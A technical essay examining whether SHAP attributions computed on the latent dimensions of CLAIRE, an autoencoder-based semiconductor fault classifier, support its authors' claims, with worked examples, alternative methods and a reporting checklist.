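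The rotation would not change the decisions of CLAIRE's classifier. Its support vector machine uses a radial kernel, which depends only on distances between latent vectors, and the other three kernels that Ghahramani and Zhou tried depend only on dot products. Rotation preserves both. Their penalty on latent variance wouldn't change either, because it sums the variances of all the dimensions, and rotation preserves that total. Two versions of CLAIRE could therefore classify every wafer the same way but produce different lists of top sensors.

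### Stretching one dimension

The bottom half of the table shows the effect of scale. Halving the second dimension, and having the decoder double it to compensate, moves A ahead of B on mean absolute value. Doubling the second dimension instead puts B first even on length, so rescaling can change a ranking by length, although rotation cannot. Unlike rotation, rescaling a single dimension changes the distances that a radial kernel uses, so the classifier would have to be retrained and might classify some cases differently.

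Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation removes differences in scale but leaves the problem of rotation. One can remove both with the latent values' covariance matrix $C$, by measuring each feature with

$$\sqrt{\Phi_i^{\top} C^{-1}\, \Phi_i}.$$

If an invertible matrix $M$ transforms the latent space, $\Phi_i$ becomes $M\Phi_i$ and $C$ becomes $MCM^{\top}$, and the $M$s cancel. But a direction in which the latent values hardly vary counts as much as one in which they vary a lot. If that low-variance direction is mostly noise, the ranking will be partly noise too.

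### Why training may prefer some axes

An engineer could reply that nobody rotated the encoder. The classifier receives the actual latent values, and the attributions for dimension 17 correctly describe how the input features produced its value. This defence is stronger if the training method favours that axis over rotated alternatives, as several common methods do.

A variational autoencoder is the clearest case. Wisinski, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder*, give the standard penalty that such a model adds to its reconstruction loss:

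$$\frac12\sum_{j}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs for dimension $j$. The noise is independent across dimensions, so the encoder can set the amount of noise separately for each axis, but not for directions between the axes.

Suppose dimension 1 is informative, with $\sigma_1^2 = 0.04$, and dimension 2 is unused, with $\sigma_2^2 = 1$. Rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared means, so only the variances can change the penalty. The first variance adds 1.13 to the penalty and the second adds 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the information lies along the diagonal, where the noise has variance $(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2$. The smallest penalty that keeps this variance at 0.04 comes from setting both variances to 0.04, which adds 2.26. This doubles the variances' contribution,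 so training favors keeping the information on one axis. But if both dimensions are equally precise before the rotation, the penalty doesn't change and training has no such preference.

Sparsity penalties similarly favour particular axes. A penalty on the sum of absolute latent values is 1 for the vector $(1, 0)$ and 1.41 for the same vector rotated by 45 degrees. Activation functions can also favour axes because they act on each coordinate separately. If the encoder's last layer sets negative values to zero, for example, it can't output a rotated vector with a negative coordinate. If the last layer is purely linear, changing its weights can produce any rotation of the latent vectors.

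CLAIRE has no sparsity penalty on its latent values, but it applies dropout and batch normalisation to them. Both act on each coordinate separately, so their effects depend on how the latent space is rotated. Ghahramani and Zhou did not test whether this dependence is enough to fix the axes.

### Whether the axes recur

If training prefers certain axes, they should reappear when the same model is trained again from a different random start. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) reports such a test, with ten training runs of a variational autoencoder that has two latent dimensions and learns from simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. With the axes swapped and signs flipped where needed to best match each pair of runs, the dimensions had an average correlation of at least 0.6 for every pair, and the mean over all pairs was 0.84.

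A mean of 0.84 is little evidence that the axes recur, because random axes would match as well. Suppose every run found the same plane, with uncorrelated and equally variable coordinates, and then turned its axes by a random angle. The best match would have a correlation between 0.71 and 1, with an average of 0.90. The experiment is still good evidence that the plane recurs.

Wisinski and colleagues trained their model, with 20 latent dimensions, on 500 simulated years of sea surface temperature, ocean heat and outgoing radiation in the tropical Pacific. The loss depended little on the random starting weights, but encoders with different axes can have nearly the same loss, so this doesn't show that the axes recur. A test would have to compare the dimensions themselves. The agreement expected by chance is lower than with two dimensions. Random directions in a 20-dimensional space would give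 each dimension a best match of about 0.49, again assuming uncorrelated and equally variable coordinates.

Whether the dimensions correspond to known factors can depend on the random seed. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) scored how closely each latent dimension matched a single factor in *dSprites*, a set of artificial images of simple shapes whose position, size and orientation the experimenter controls. For a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on its penalty, the score ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds. The score varied much less for FactorVAE, which has a different training objective.

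Results for sparse autoencoders are more encouraging. These have many latent features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers use them to interpret the internal values of language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained sparse autoencoder. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction. The unstable features had little effect individually, but together they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs, and each run divided those subspaces into different features.

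Theory also suggests that a latent space as a whole is easier to identify than its individual axes. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that, for a class of models of binary data, the decoder becomes fixed up to a rotation as the number of observed features grows. If the same were true of an encoder, attributions for single dimensions would not be reproducible, but the length of a feature's vector of attributions across all the latent dimensions would be.

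Lengths may not be reproducible either. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) found that Euclidean distances between latent vectors changed significantly between runs. It uses differential geometry to define other distances that the data do determine. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that even for a linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines whether distances agree across runs, because it selects the invertible map that the decoder undoes. The covariance-adjusted measure would still agree in that linear case. The paper's predictions held in the linear models, but several failed in ordinary trained networks.

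To check whether dimension 17 of an encoder is a stable axis, one can train a few more encoders with different seeds. If each has a dimension that closely matches it, the axis is probably not an accident of the seed. With 64 dimensions, the best match among random directions would have a correlation of about a third. One can also use regression to predict dimension 17 from all the latent values of another run. If the prediction is good but no single dimension matches, the other run encodes the same information across several dimensions.

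### Giving a dimension a name

Some individual dimensions track something known. Several of Wisinski and colleagues' dimensions follow El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, and one dimension of the cancer encoder XOmiVAE differed by sex. Attributing such a dimension to input features is meaningful, whether or not the dimension would reappear in another run. But in both cases, researchers learned what the dimensions tracked by comparing them with outside variables, not by reading their attributions.

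Attributions are a poor way to identify what a latent dimension represents. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, trained 120 variational autoencoders on each of two image sets, with objectives meant to give each dimension a separate meaning. They used a gradient-based form of SHAP to map which pixels mattered to each dimension. The maps were hard to interpret, even for the models whose maps overlapped least. One dimension responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to its edges in a similar image, and several dimensions often depended on the same part of an image.

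Training the dimensions more strongly to have separate meanings didn't reliably reduce the overlap between their maps. The overlap fell slightly on handwritten digits but rose on dSprites. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different factors can depend on the same pixels. A shape's position and size both affect the pixels at its edges, so two dimensions that represent them perfectly would have similar maps. The same could happen in an industrial plant if the average temperature and the rate of heat loss both depended on the same two thermometers.

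Correlating dimensions with outside variables can also mislead, because a weak correlation can be statistically significant. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, trained an autoencoder on brain scans of 818 people, some healthy and some with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment. They reduced the latent values to a few components and related these to 116 brain regions. They note that with 300 people, a correlation of just over 0.11 is statistically significant, although it explains only 1.2% of the variance.

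Gorriz and colleagues therefore added a stricter test of whether a component and a region together separated the diagnostic groups. The result depended heavily on how they computed the components. When they compared healthy people with those with mild impairment, none of the 116 regions passed with principal component analysis, but all 116 passed with partial least squares, which uses the diagnoses to construct its components. They attributed this to overfitting. When they compared healthy people with Alzheimer's patients, the first two principal components passed for every region. That doesn't help name the components, because a component related to the whole brain doesn't represent any particular part of it.

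They didn't retrain the autoencoder to see which components recur, and they used SHAP to explain reconstruction error instead of latent values. But their warning applies to anyone who searches for correlations between 64 dimensions and 500 sensors. That makes 32,000 pairs, so about 1,600 would pass a 5% significance test even if no dimension were related to any sensor.

### Explaining the whole latent vector

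Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid choosing a dimension by explaining a single number computed from all of them. For a sample $x$ and encoder $f$, they define

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle = \sum_{l} f_l(x)\, f_l(\tilde x)$$

and attribute $g_x$ to the input features. The first factor stays fixed at the sample's own latent vector, and masking changes only the second. A feature gets a positive score if including it moves the latent vector in the direction of the sample's actual latent vector. They call the scores label-free importance because the method needs no labelled output.

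Rotation has no effect on the scores, since $\langle Qz, Q\tilde z\rangle = \langle z, \tilde z\rangle$ for any rotation $Q$. Because Shapley values are linear, the score of feature $i$ is also

$$b_i = \sum_{l} f_l(x)\,\phi_i^{(l)},$$

so someone who has already computed SHAP values for every dimension can get it by multiplication and addition, without running the encoder again. In the two-feature example, the latent vector is $(1.6, 0.6)$. Feature A scores $1.6 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 1.6$, and feature B scores $1.6 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 1.32$. They sum to 2.92, the squared length of the latent vector. After the 45-degree rotation, the latent vector is $(0.71, 1.56)$ and the scores are still 1.6 and 1.32.

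The method's scores depend on where the latent space has its zero. If we subtract 2 from the first dimension and have the decoder add it back, no SHAP value changes, but the latent vector becomes $(-0.4, 0.6)$ and the scores become −0.4 for A and 0.12 for B. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify weighting by the latent values by arguing that an inactive neuron outputs zero. This is reasonable for activation functions that cut off negative values, but not for latent values that vary around an arbitrary mean. Subtracting the base values from the latent vector before using it as weights removes this dependence. The scores then sum to the squared distance between the sample's latent vector and the average one, but they still change if one dimension is stretched.

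In tests on images, heartbeats and a network trained without labels, masking the highest-scoring inputs moved the latent vector much further than masking random ones. A score that doesn't change when the latent space is rotated can still differ between encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained encoders on the same digits to reconstruct images, remove noise or fill in missing parts, and the importance maps of any two encoders had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.39. The maps differed because the training task changed which pixels each encoder relied on, not because of the choice of latent coordinates.

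### Similar to what?

Label-free importance explains why a sample's latent vector resembles itself, which is seldom what anyone wants to know. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose the comparison. The user supplies a set of samples called the corpus, $\mathcal{C}$, and a contrasting set called the foil, $\mathcal{F}$. The number to explain is

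$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \cos\bigl(f(\tilde x), f(c)\bigr) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{F}} \cos\bigl(f(\tilde x), f(u)\bigr),$$

where the cosine is 1 for latent vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. With failed wafers as the corpus and good wafers as the foil, a sensor's attribution shows how much it makes this wafer's latent vector resemble those of failures more than those of successes. A process engineer can use that without knowing what any dimension represents.

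The foil rows help define the output that SHAP explains, while the background rows fill in absent inputs. The two are easy to confuse, and an analyst could use good wafers for both, but they are separate choices. The attributions for this output still depend on the background data and the masking rule.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on bone X-rays by adding pixels to a blurred image in order of importance and recording the predicted probability of the corpus class. For images from the other class, the probability averaged 0.59 with their method, 0.41 with pixels in random order and 0.33 with label-free importance. Label-free importance did worse than random order because it finds the pixels that make an image resemble itself, and in these images those pixels lower the probability of the corpus class. For images from the corpus class, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.84 for their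 method and 0.70 for label-free importance. A corpus of 20 samples did about as well as larger ones, so the method could work even where failures are rare.

Cosines stay the same when the latent space rotates or all its dimensions stretch equally, but they change when only one dimension stretches or the origin moves. It therefore makes sense to centre and standardise the latent values first. Lin and colleagues also point out that the method can't explain similarity to a corpus the encoder has learned nothing about. If failed and good wafers have the same mixture of latent vectors, the attributions will describe noise.

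### Ranking the dimensions, or fixing them in advance

Genomics researchers often do want individual dimensions, because each might represent a biological process. *PAUSE*, a method by Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023), first finds out which dimensions are worth explaining. It treats the latent dimensions as the players and the reconstruction loss $\ell(z) = \|x - f_{\text{dec}}(z)\|^2$ as the quantity to divide. Starting from a baseline $z'$, such as the average latent vector, it follows a straight line to the sample's latent vector $z$ and credits each dimension with its part of the change in loss:

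$$\phi_j = (z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\bigl(z' + \alpha(z - z')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The results sum to $\ell(z) - \ell(z')$, and their average over samples measures how much of the variation in the data each dimension accounts for. PAUSE then uses the same line-following method to attribute the most important dimensions to genes.

Stretching a dimension doesn't affect this ranking, because the slope shrinks by the same factor as the distance grows, but rotating the latent space does. Suppose a linear decoder that preserves lengths reconstructs a sample perfectly from the latent vector $(1.6, 0.6)$, and the baseline is zero. The two dimensions then reduce the loss by $1.6^2 = 2.56$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$. After the 45-degree rotation, they reduce it by 0.50 and 2.42, so the second dimension is now more important.

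Janizek and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by fixing the axes before training. In their main models, each latent dimension belongs to a known biological pathway and receives input only from that pathway's genes, so training can't rotate one pathway into another. When they replaced the dimensions ranked highest by their method, PAUSE, with their averages, the reconstruction error rose faster than with any other ranking they tried. The same was true for an ordinary variational autoencoder without pathways.

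When several dimensions share a pathway, the axes within it may still be arbitrary. One model had four dimensions for a pathway involved in activating immune cells, and the same two genes, PTPRC and PTPN22, ranked highest for all four. The first dimension rises with PTPRC and falls with PTPN22, while the second falls with both. If these effects were linear and equally strong, rotating these two dimensions by 45 degrees would produce one dimension for each gene. The original axes were still useful, because the second dimension separated stimulated cells from unstimulated ones and the first did not. Mean absolute SHAP values alone would not have shown the difference in signs.

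An engineer could group a plant's sensors by machine or process step and give each group its own latent dimensions. An attribution would then at least concern a named part of the plant. But the encoder could no longer combine readings from different machines in one dimension, which might reduce accuracy if faults show up in how the machines interact.

PAUSE ranks dimensions by how much they help reconstruction, but a rare fault may hardly affect reconstruction. In cells from mice infected with a parasite, a pathway for presenting foreign proteins to the immune system was among the ten best for distinguishing infected cells from healthy ones, but PAUSE didn't rank it highly. Where labels exist, Janizek and colleagues recommend ranking dimensions both by how much they help reconstruction and by how well they separate the labelled groups. CLAIRE has labels, but its developers would need to keep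 the decoder to run PAUSE.

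## From latent attributions to the model's decision

Ranking latent dimensions by how well they separate labelled groups connects them to an outcome people care about. CLAIRE's SHAP analysis doesn't include this step. It explains the encoder, and a support vector machine then makes the decision. Ghahramani and Zhou still draw conclusions from it about both the classifier and the factory. They write that higher readings of Feature 13 make a semiconductor product more likely to be classified as faulty, and that the analysis identifies "the true root causes of faults".

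### What the encoder's attributions can guarantee

The best argument for stopping at the encoder is that the classifier sees nothing else. If $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the classifier's score, the decision depends only on $g(f(x))$, so a sensor that never changes the latent values can't change the decision. CLAIRE's classifier even allows a numerical limit, because the slope of its similarity function $\exp(-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2)$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\gamma/e}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. If the stored vectors have weights $\alpha_j$, a sensor that moves the latent vector by $\Delta z$ changes the score by

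$$|\Delta g| \le \sqrt{2\gamma/e}\,\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_j\Bigr)\,\|\Delta z\|.$$

A sensor that can have little effect on the latent vector can therefore have little effect on the score. Ghahramani and Zhou also include classification error in the training loss, so training favors an encoder that keeps information about faults.

However, $\Delta z$ is the movement that a change in the sensor causes, not the sensor's SHAP value. SHAP averages over many movements, which can cancel, so a sensor with a latent attribution of zero can still contribute to the decision. Suppose $z = x_1x_2$ and the score is $z^2$. The sample is $(1, 0)$ and the background rows are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. When only $x_1$ is known, $z$ is 1 for one row and −1 for the other, which average 0. For every other coalition $z$ is 0, so both latent attributions are 0. But the score averages 1 when only $x_1$ is known and is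 0 for every other coalition, so the attributions for the score are ½ for $x_1$ and −½ for $x_2$.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. Suppose $z_1 = 5x_1$, $z_2 = x_2$, and the decision score is $z_2$. For the sample $(1,1)$ and a background of zeros, the attributions are:

| Output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimension $z_1$ | 5 | 0 |
| Latent dimension $z_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value over both dimensions | 2.5 | 0.5 |
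| Decision score | 0 | 1 |

The input $x_1$ leads the latent ranking by five to one but adds nothing to the decision. An autoencoder could easily learn a latent dimension like $z_1$, because it must encode $x_1$ to reconstruct the input, whether or not $x_1$ is related to faults.

CLAIRE's support vector machine compares samples by the distance between their latent vectors, so every latent dimension has some effect, and those with a wide spread count the most. But if good and failed runs vary alike along $z_1$, moving a sample along it makes the sample less similar to both groups, and the other dimensions still determine which group it resembles more. Ghahramani and Zhou report no attributions for the classifier, so it is unknown how far CLAIRE's latent ranking differs from a ranking for its decisions.

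The CLAIRE paper compares latent spaces using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of latent values that best separates the two classes. This sum is a better target for attribution than an average over 64 dimensions. On SECOM, the class means of the sum are about four standard deviations apart for CLAIRE and less than half a standard deviation apart for the other autoencoders. Because Shapley values are linear, applying the same weights to a sensor's latent attributions and adding them up would give that sensor's contribution to the sum, with no further encoder runs. The sign would show which class the sensor pushes the sum toward. These contributions would still not explain the support vector machine, which is nonlinear.

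### Reading the signs

The claim about Feature 13 comes from a dependence plot, which shows a sensor's attributions against its readings. The attributions generally rise with the reading, especially when Feature 26 is also high. These attributions are for the encoder's output, so a positive one means only that the sensor raised a latent value. Ghahramani and Zhou take it to mean that the product is more likely to be classified as faulty, but whether a higher latent value favours a fault depends on the classifier. Multiplying a latent dimension by −1 throughout reverses the sign of all its attributions but doesn't change the distances between latent vectors or the decisions.

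The paper codes success as 1 and failure as 0 when describing the data, but calls the failures Class 1 when discussing the SHAP results. Attributions for the classifier's score would have opposite meanings under the two codings. Anyone repeating the analysis should first score a few known failures to see whether a higher score means success or failure.

Ghahramani and Zhou also compare the two classes and find that Features 13, 24 and 12 consistently have high SHAP values for faulty predictions. The encoder and background data alone could produce this pattern. A linear encoder's attributions grow with a reading's distance from the background mean. If most background rows are good runs, failed runs will tend to be farther from that mean on any sensor whose readings change when something goes wrong. High SHAP values in failed runs then show that these readings are unusual, which comparing the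 raw readings of good and failed runs would also show.

### Running SHAP through to the decision

The remedy is to run SHAP on a single function that combines the encoder and the classifier, taking sensor readings as input and returning the decision score. In the example above, this gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ an attribution of 1. The arbitrary choice of latent axes also stops mattering, because rotating the latent space doesn't change the score of CLAIRE's classifier. The extra computation is modest. With 1,000 stored vectors of 64 numbers each, the classifier adds about 64,000 multiplications to the encoder's 72,000.

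Latent attributions can also be a step in this calculation. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend Deep SHAP to chains of models, such as a neural network that extracts features for a second model. For a single background row $b$, a sensor's attribution for the final score is

$$\psi_i = \sum_l \phi_i^{(l)}\,\frac{\psi_l}{z_l(x) - z_l(b)},$$

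where $\phi_i^{(l)}$ is sensor $i$'s attribution for latent dimension $l$ and $\psi_l$ is that dimension's own attribution for the score. The fraction is the credit that the classifier gives per unit of change in the latent value. In the example it is 0/5 for $z_1$ and 1/1 for $z_2$, so $x_1$ gets $5 \times 0 = 0$ and $x_2$ gets $1 \times 1 = 1$. The method repeats this for every background row and averages the results.

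Like Deep SHAP, this method is faster than a black-box estimator but only approximate for nonlinear models. Its main advantage is that each model's owner can compute part of the attribution. A bank that buys credit scores from another company can't run SHAP through a model it doesn't have, but the two companies can pass attributions from one model to the other. Chen, Lundberg and Lee cover linear models, neural networks and decision trees. CLAIRE's two models are on the same computer, so wrapping them in a single function is simpler.

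The wrapped function also has to be the one that makes the decisions. *Interpretable Multiple-Instance Learning of Glomerular Pathomics and Subtype Ratios for eGFR Classification* (2026) describes a model that classifies patients' kidney function from measurements of many glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. The model normally encodes each glomerulus separately and then combines the results. To keep the number of features manageable, the researchers first averaged each patient's measurements using the model's attention weights, then ran Kernel SHAP from this average to the class probabilities. They caution that the attributions describe the averaged patient and don't exactly decompose the model's usual decision. Encoding an average can give a different result from averaging the encodings, so it is worth checking that the wrapped function and the real system agree on complete, unmasked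 samples.

### What one number per sensor leaves out

Even exact attributions for the decision score don't reveal the rule that produced it. Suppose two sensors read $(1, 1)$ in the sample and $(0, 0)$ in the background. One fault detector outputs 1 only if both readings are high and 0 otherwise, and another outputs the average of the two readings. Both give each sensor an attribution of ½. If one reading then returns to normal, the first detector's score drops to 0 and the second's to ½. An operator who knew only the attributions couldn't predict which would happen. Some SHAP variants report interactions between pairs of features separately, but 500 sensors form about 125,000 pairs.

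SHAP values also don't show the order of the computation. One encoder could pass two temperatures to the classifier, which subtracts them, while another could subtract them itself and pass on only the difference. Both systems produce the same score for every input, so their exact SHAP values are identical. This matters because Ghahramani and Zhou want to explain CLAIRE's "internal decision logic". SHAP values computed for the final decision show how much each reading contributed relative to the background, but finding where the system compares two readings requires examining the latent values and the layers.

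### "True root causes"

A root cause is a fact about the plant, as in the example of the overheated heater, and it may be missing from the attribution ranking. If a pump overheats because its bearing fails and no sensor measures the bearing, the temperature reading may be the best sign of trouble and correctly receive the highest attribution.

A sensor can also rank highly even if its readings are unrelated to faults. Suppose thermometer A measures a machine's own heat plus the temperature of the room, and thermometer B measures only the room. A good fault score is $A - B$, which removes the effect of room temperature. On an average day the room is at 20 degrees and the machine adds 40, so A reads 60. On a hot day the room is at 30, A reads 70, and the score is still 40. Under independent masking, A gets an attribution of +10 and B gets −10. Both attributions are correct for this model, but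 B will be among the top sensors on hot days even when nothing is wrong with the machine.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists similar errors from published studies. One is to assume that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Another is to conclude that the higher-ranked of two features matters more for the underlying phenomenon. Both inferences require causal assumptions that the attribution method doesn't provide.

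Elsewhere in the paper, Ghahramani and Zhou more carefully describe their analysis as a bridge to diagnosis, which process experts would have to complete with knowledge of the sensors and known faults. It is reasonable to use the attributions this way, as a list of sensors to inspect. Ghahramani and Zhou could also have tested the stronger claim on the Tennessee Eastman data, because these come from a simulated plant with labelled fault types. They could have compared the top-ranked variables for each fault type with the disturbance that the simulation introduced.

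### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt that Shapley values measure importance well, even for the decision score. Kumar and colleagues call the choice of masking rule a catch-22. They show that adding a redundant column can change the other columns' conditional attributions.

Suppose a fault score is the product of a vibration reading and a temperature reading, which are independent and average zero, and the score for this sample is 6. SHAP attributes 3 to each sensor. If the plant adds a second thermometer that always agrees with the first, the model could produce exactly the same scores as before, but conditional masking would now attribute 4 to the vibration sensor and 1 to each thermometer. The vibration sensor's share rises because it completes the product in two thirds of the possible orders of adding the sensors, instead of half.

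They also object to the equal split in the two-sensor case, where the attributions are 3 and 3 whether the readings are 2 and 3 or 0.1 and 60. I find this less troubling than the effect of the extra thermometer, because setting either reading to its average of zero would remove the whole score.

In another of their examples, a person's score is $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population, so the average score is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, and $x$ gets an attribution of +2. Since $x$ is above average and its attribution is positive, this person might act on the explanation by raising $x$ further, but 2 is the highest possible score and any change in $x$ lowers the score.

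Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people will notice such problems. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use. In another case, managers decided a model was useful because its list of important features matched their intuitions. Ghahramani and Zhou hope SHAP will help experts validate CLAIRE, but a plausible ranking is weak evidence if experts tend to accept whatever looks familiar.

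*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, formalises the problem of misleading signs by proving that, for some questions about a model's behaviour, conclusions drawn from certain attributions can be no better than random guesses. The theorem applies to methods that are complete, meaning locally accurate, and linear, meaning that they satisfy Shapley's postulate about sums of games as applied to models. SHAP with independent masking meets both conditions.

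An example with one input shows how this can happen. Let the background be 0 and the sample 1, and compare the models $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$. Both output 0 at the background and 1 at the sample, so the attribution is 1 in both cases. At the sample, however, the first model has slope 1 and the second has slope $-1$. Anyone using only the attribution to predict whether a small increase in $x$ will raise the output must give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about one of them.

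The argument assumes that the possible models include functions that bend between the background and the sample, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the sample, while the background reaches farther away. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve a decision, and to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Their experiments on real data also gave results close to random guessing.

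The theorem still allows attributions to be informative in some cases. For example, if we know that a score rises steadily with every reading, a positive attribution shows that the reading is above at least some of the background. The proof covers SHAP only with independent masking, and the paper leaves the conditional version to future work. SHAP is both complete and linear, so people are wrong when they summarise the result as proving that no method can be both.

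### A definite answer to a stated question

Defenders of SHAP can accept all these examples. They treat an attribution as the answer to a contrastive question, which has exactly one answer once the analyst fixes the output, the background and the masking rule. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of Shapley methods makes the usual uniqueness claim meaningless, but they also prove a uniqueness result for the version that compares a sample with one reference input. Watson argues that changing the reference data changes the interpretation of the attributions but not their essential character.

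Chen, Lundberg and Lee give an example using a model that predicts death within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and sex had large attributions. When they compared him with other older men, sex had no attribution, age had a smaller one, and physical activity had a much larger one. Neither comparison is wrong, but an epidemiologist would probably prefer the second.

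This reply justifies the numbers but not the conclusions that the sceptics attack. In the example with two models, the attribution of 1 correctly describes the difference between 0 and 1 for both. It doesn't show whether a slightly higher $x$ would raise the output, but that is easy to test. At $x = 1.1$, the first model outputs 1.1 and the second 0.88. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly. Likewise, to learn whether higher readings of Feature 13 make a "faulty" verdict from CLAIRE more likely, one should raise the reading and check the verdict.

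### Which checks support which claims

Different claims about a sensor need different evidence:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The decision depends on this sensor | Change its reading over its realistic range and watch the classifier's score |
| A higher reading makes a "faulty" verdict more likely | Raise the reading in small steps from its actual value, on many samples |
| The software estimated the attributions accurately | Add inputs whose true attributions are known |
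| The sensor's rank isn't an accident of training | Retrain the whole system with other random seeds |
| The rank doesn't depend on one choice of comparison | Repeat with other backgrounds and maskers |
| The sensor measures a cause of faults | Change the real quantity, in the plant or in a simulator |

An attribution can explain the right output and still fail to identify what happens when the inputs change. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to the other half of a system like CLAIRE's, the step from latent features to a prediction. Sparse autoencoders produced the latent features, and small classifiers made predictions from them. The study switched features off or strengthened them and measured the effect. Attributions identified the effects better than chance for edits that inserted something, but not for edits that removed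 something. Attributions for individual examples were also more faithful than averages over many examples. These results are a reason to be cautious about CLAIRE's global ranking, which averages over both samples and latent dimensions, and to test changes in both directions.

A fake sensor that the wrapper deletes tests the estimator, but not whether the ranking reflects the decision. To test that, one could add two groups of ten fake sensors before training. One group would be noisy copies of a random number unrelated to faults, and the other would be noisy copies of a number that is higher in failed runs. Training favors encoding both groups, because one latent value helps reconstruct ten columns. If both groups rank highly for the latent values but only the fault-related group ranks highly for the decision score, the latent ranking is a poor guide to the decision.

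Chen, Lundberg and Lee planted an error in US health survey data and found that whether SHAP revealed it depended on which output they explained. They trained a model on surveys up to 2008 to predict death, then recorded body weight in pounds instead of kilograms in the test data from 2011 onwards. Attributions for the prediction looked much as they had in training, so the error was easy to miss. Attributions for the model's loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is, revealed the error among people who had died but not clearly among those who hadn't.

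Correlated sensors make rankings unstable under retraining, even when SHAP describes each model perfectly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves this. Suppose two inputs carry the same information and equally good models rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same across these models must then be wrong about some of them, so the only way to be both stable and faithful is to leave the two inputs tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining.

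One recommendation is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the average gap is too small to trust. If $\Delta$ is the true gap between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gap across models, it takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models to reduce the chance of getting the order wrong to 5%. In CLAIRE's SECOM ranking, Feature 13 leads Feature 5 by only 0.0012. If that were the true gap and the standard deviation across seeds were 0.004, it would take about 30 models to reach that 5% level.

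Attributions for the decision score are much easier to compare across retrained systems than latent attributions. Latent dimension 17 may represent something else after retraining, but the score still measures how faulty a product looks, though its scale may differ. Averaging the score's attributions over retrained systems shows what this kind of system tends to learn from the data. An auditor who asks about the system the factory uses needs that system's own attributions, even if they would change with retraining.

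A ranking is more convincing if it holds across several reasonable backgrounds and maskers, but different rankings don't prove that any of them is wrong, because a sensor can predict the decision without affecting it.

### A reporting checklist, applied to CLAIRE

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Its purpose is to let other researchers reproduce the numbers and judge whether they suit the question. They offer it as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. This is how CLAIRE's published account compares with it:

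| Item | What to report | CLAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training and the output explained | Partly. The paper describes the model and explains latent dimensions, but draws conclusions about faults |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how plots and rankings transform the attributions | Partly. Features are sensor columns and rankings use absolute values, but the number of SECOM columns left after cleaning is missing |
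| R3 | Background data | Partly. The first $k$ training rows, with no value for $k$ |
| R4 | Masking rule | Yes. SHAP's independent masker |
| R5 | How the software chose coalitions | No. The algorithm leaves the choice of estimator to SHAP |
| R6 | Which mathematical guarantees hold | No |
| R7 | Number of evaluations, random seeds and uncertainty | No |
| R8 | Sanity checks, such as repeating the analysis with random weights | No |
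| R9 | Tests of faithfulness and stability | No |
| R10 | Known weaknesses that apply | No. The paper calls industrial data highly correlated but doesn't discuss what this does to the attributions |

Filling most of these gaps would take one sentence each. Sarpong and Commey's example, an invented credit-risk model, covers all ten items in one paragraph, including a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Only R8 and R9 would require Ghahramani and Zhou to run new tests. The random-weights check is especially useful for an encoder. If an untrained encoder produces nearly the same ranking of sensors, the ranking reflects how the readings vary rather than what the encoder has learned.

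A study could complete all ten checklist items and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the items cover the output being explained but not the claims based on it. For CLAIRE, an accurate entry under R1 would be "one latent dimension of the encoder". A reader could compare that entry with the sentence about true root causes and see that they concern different things.
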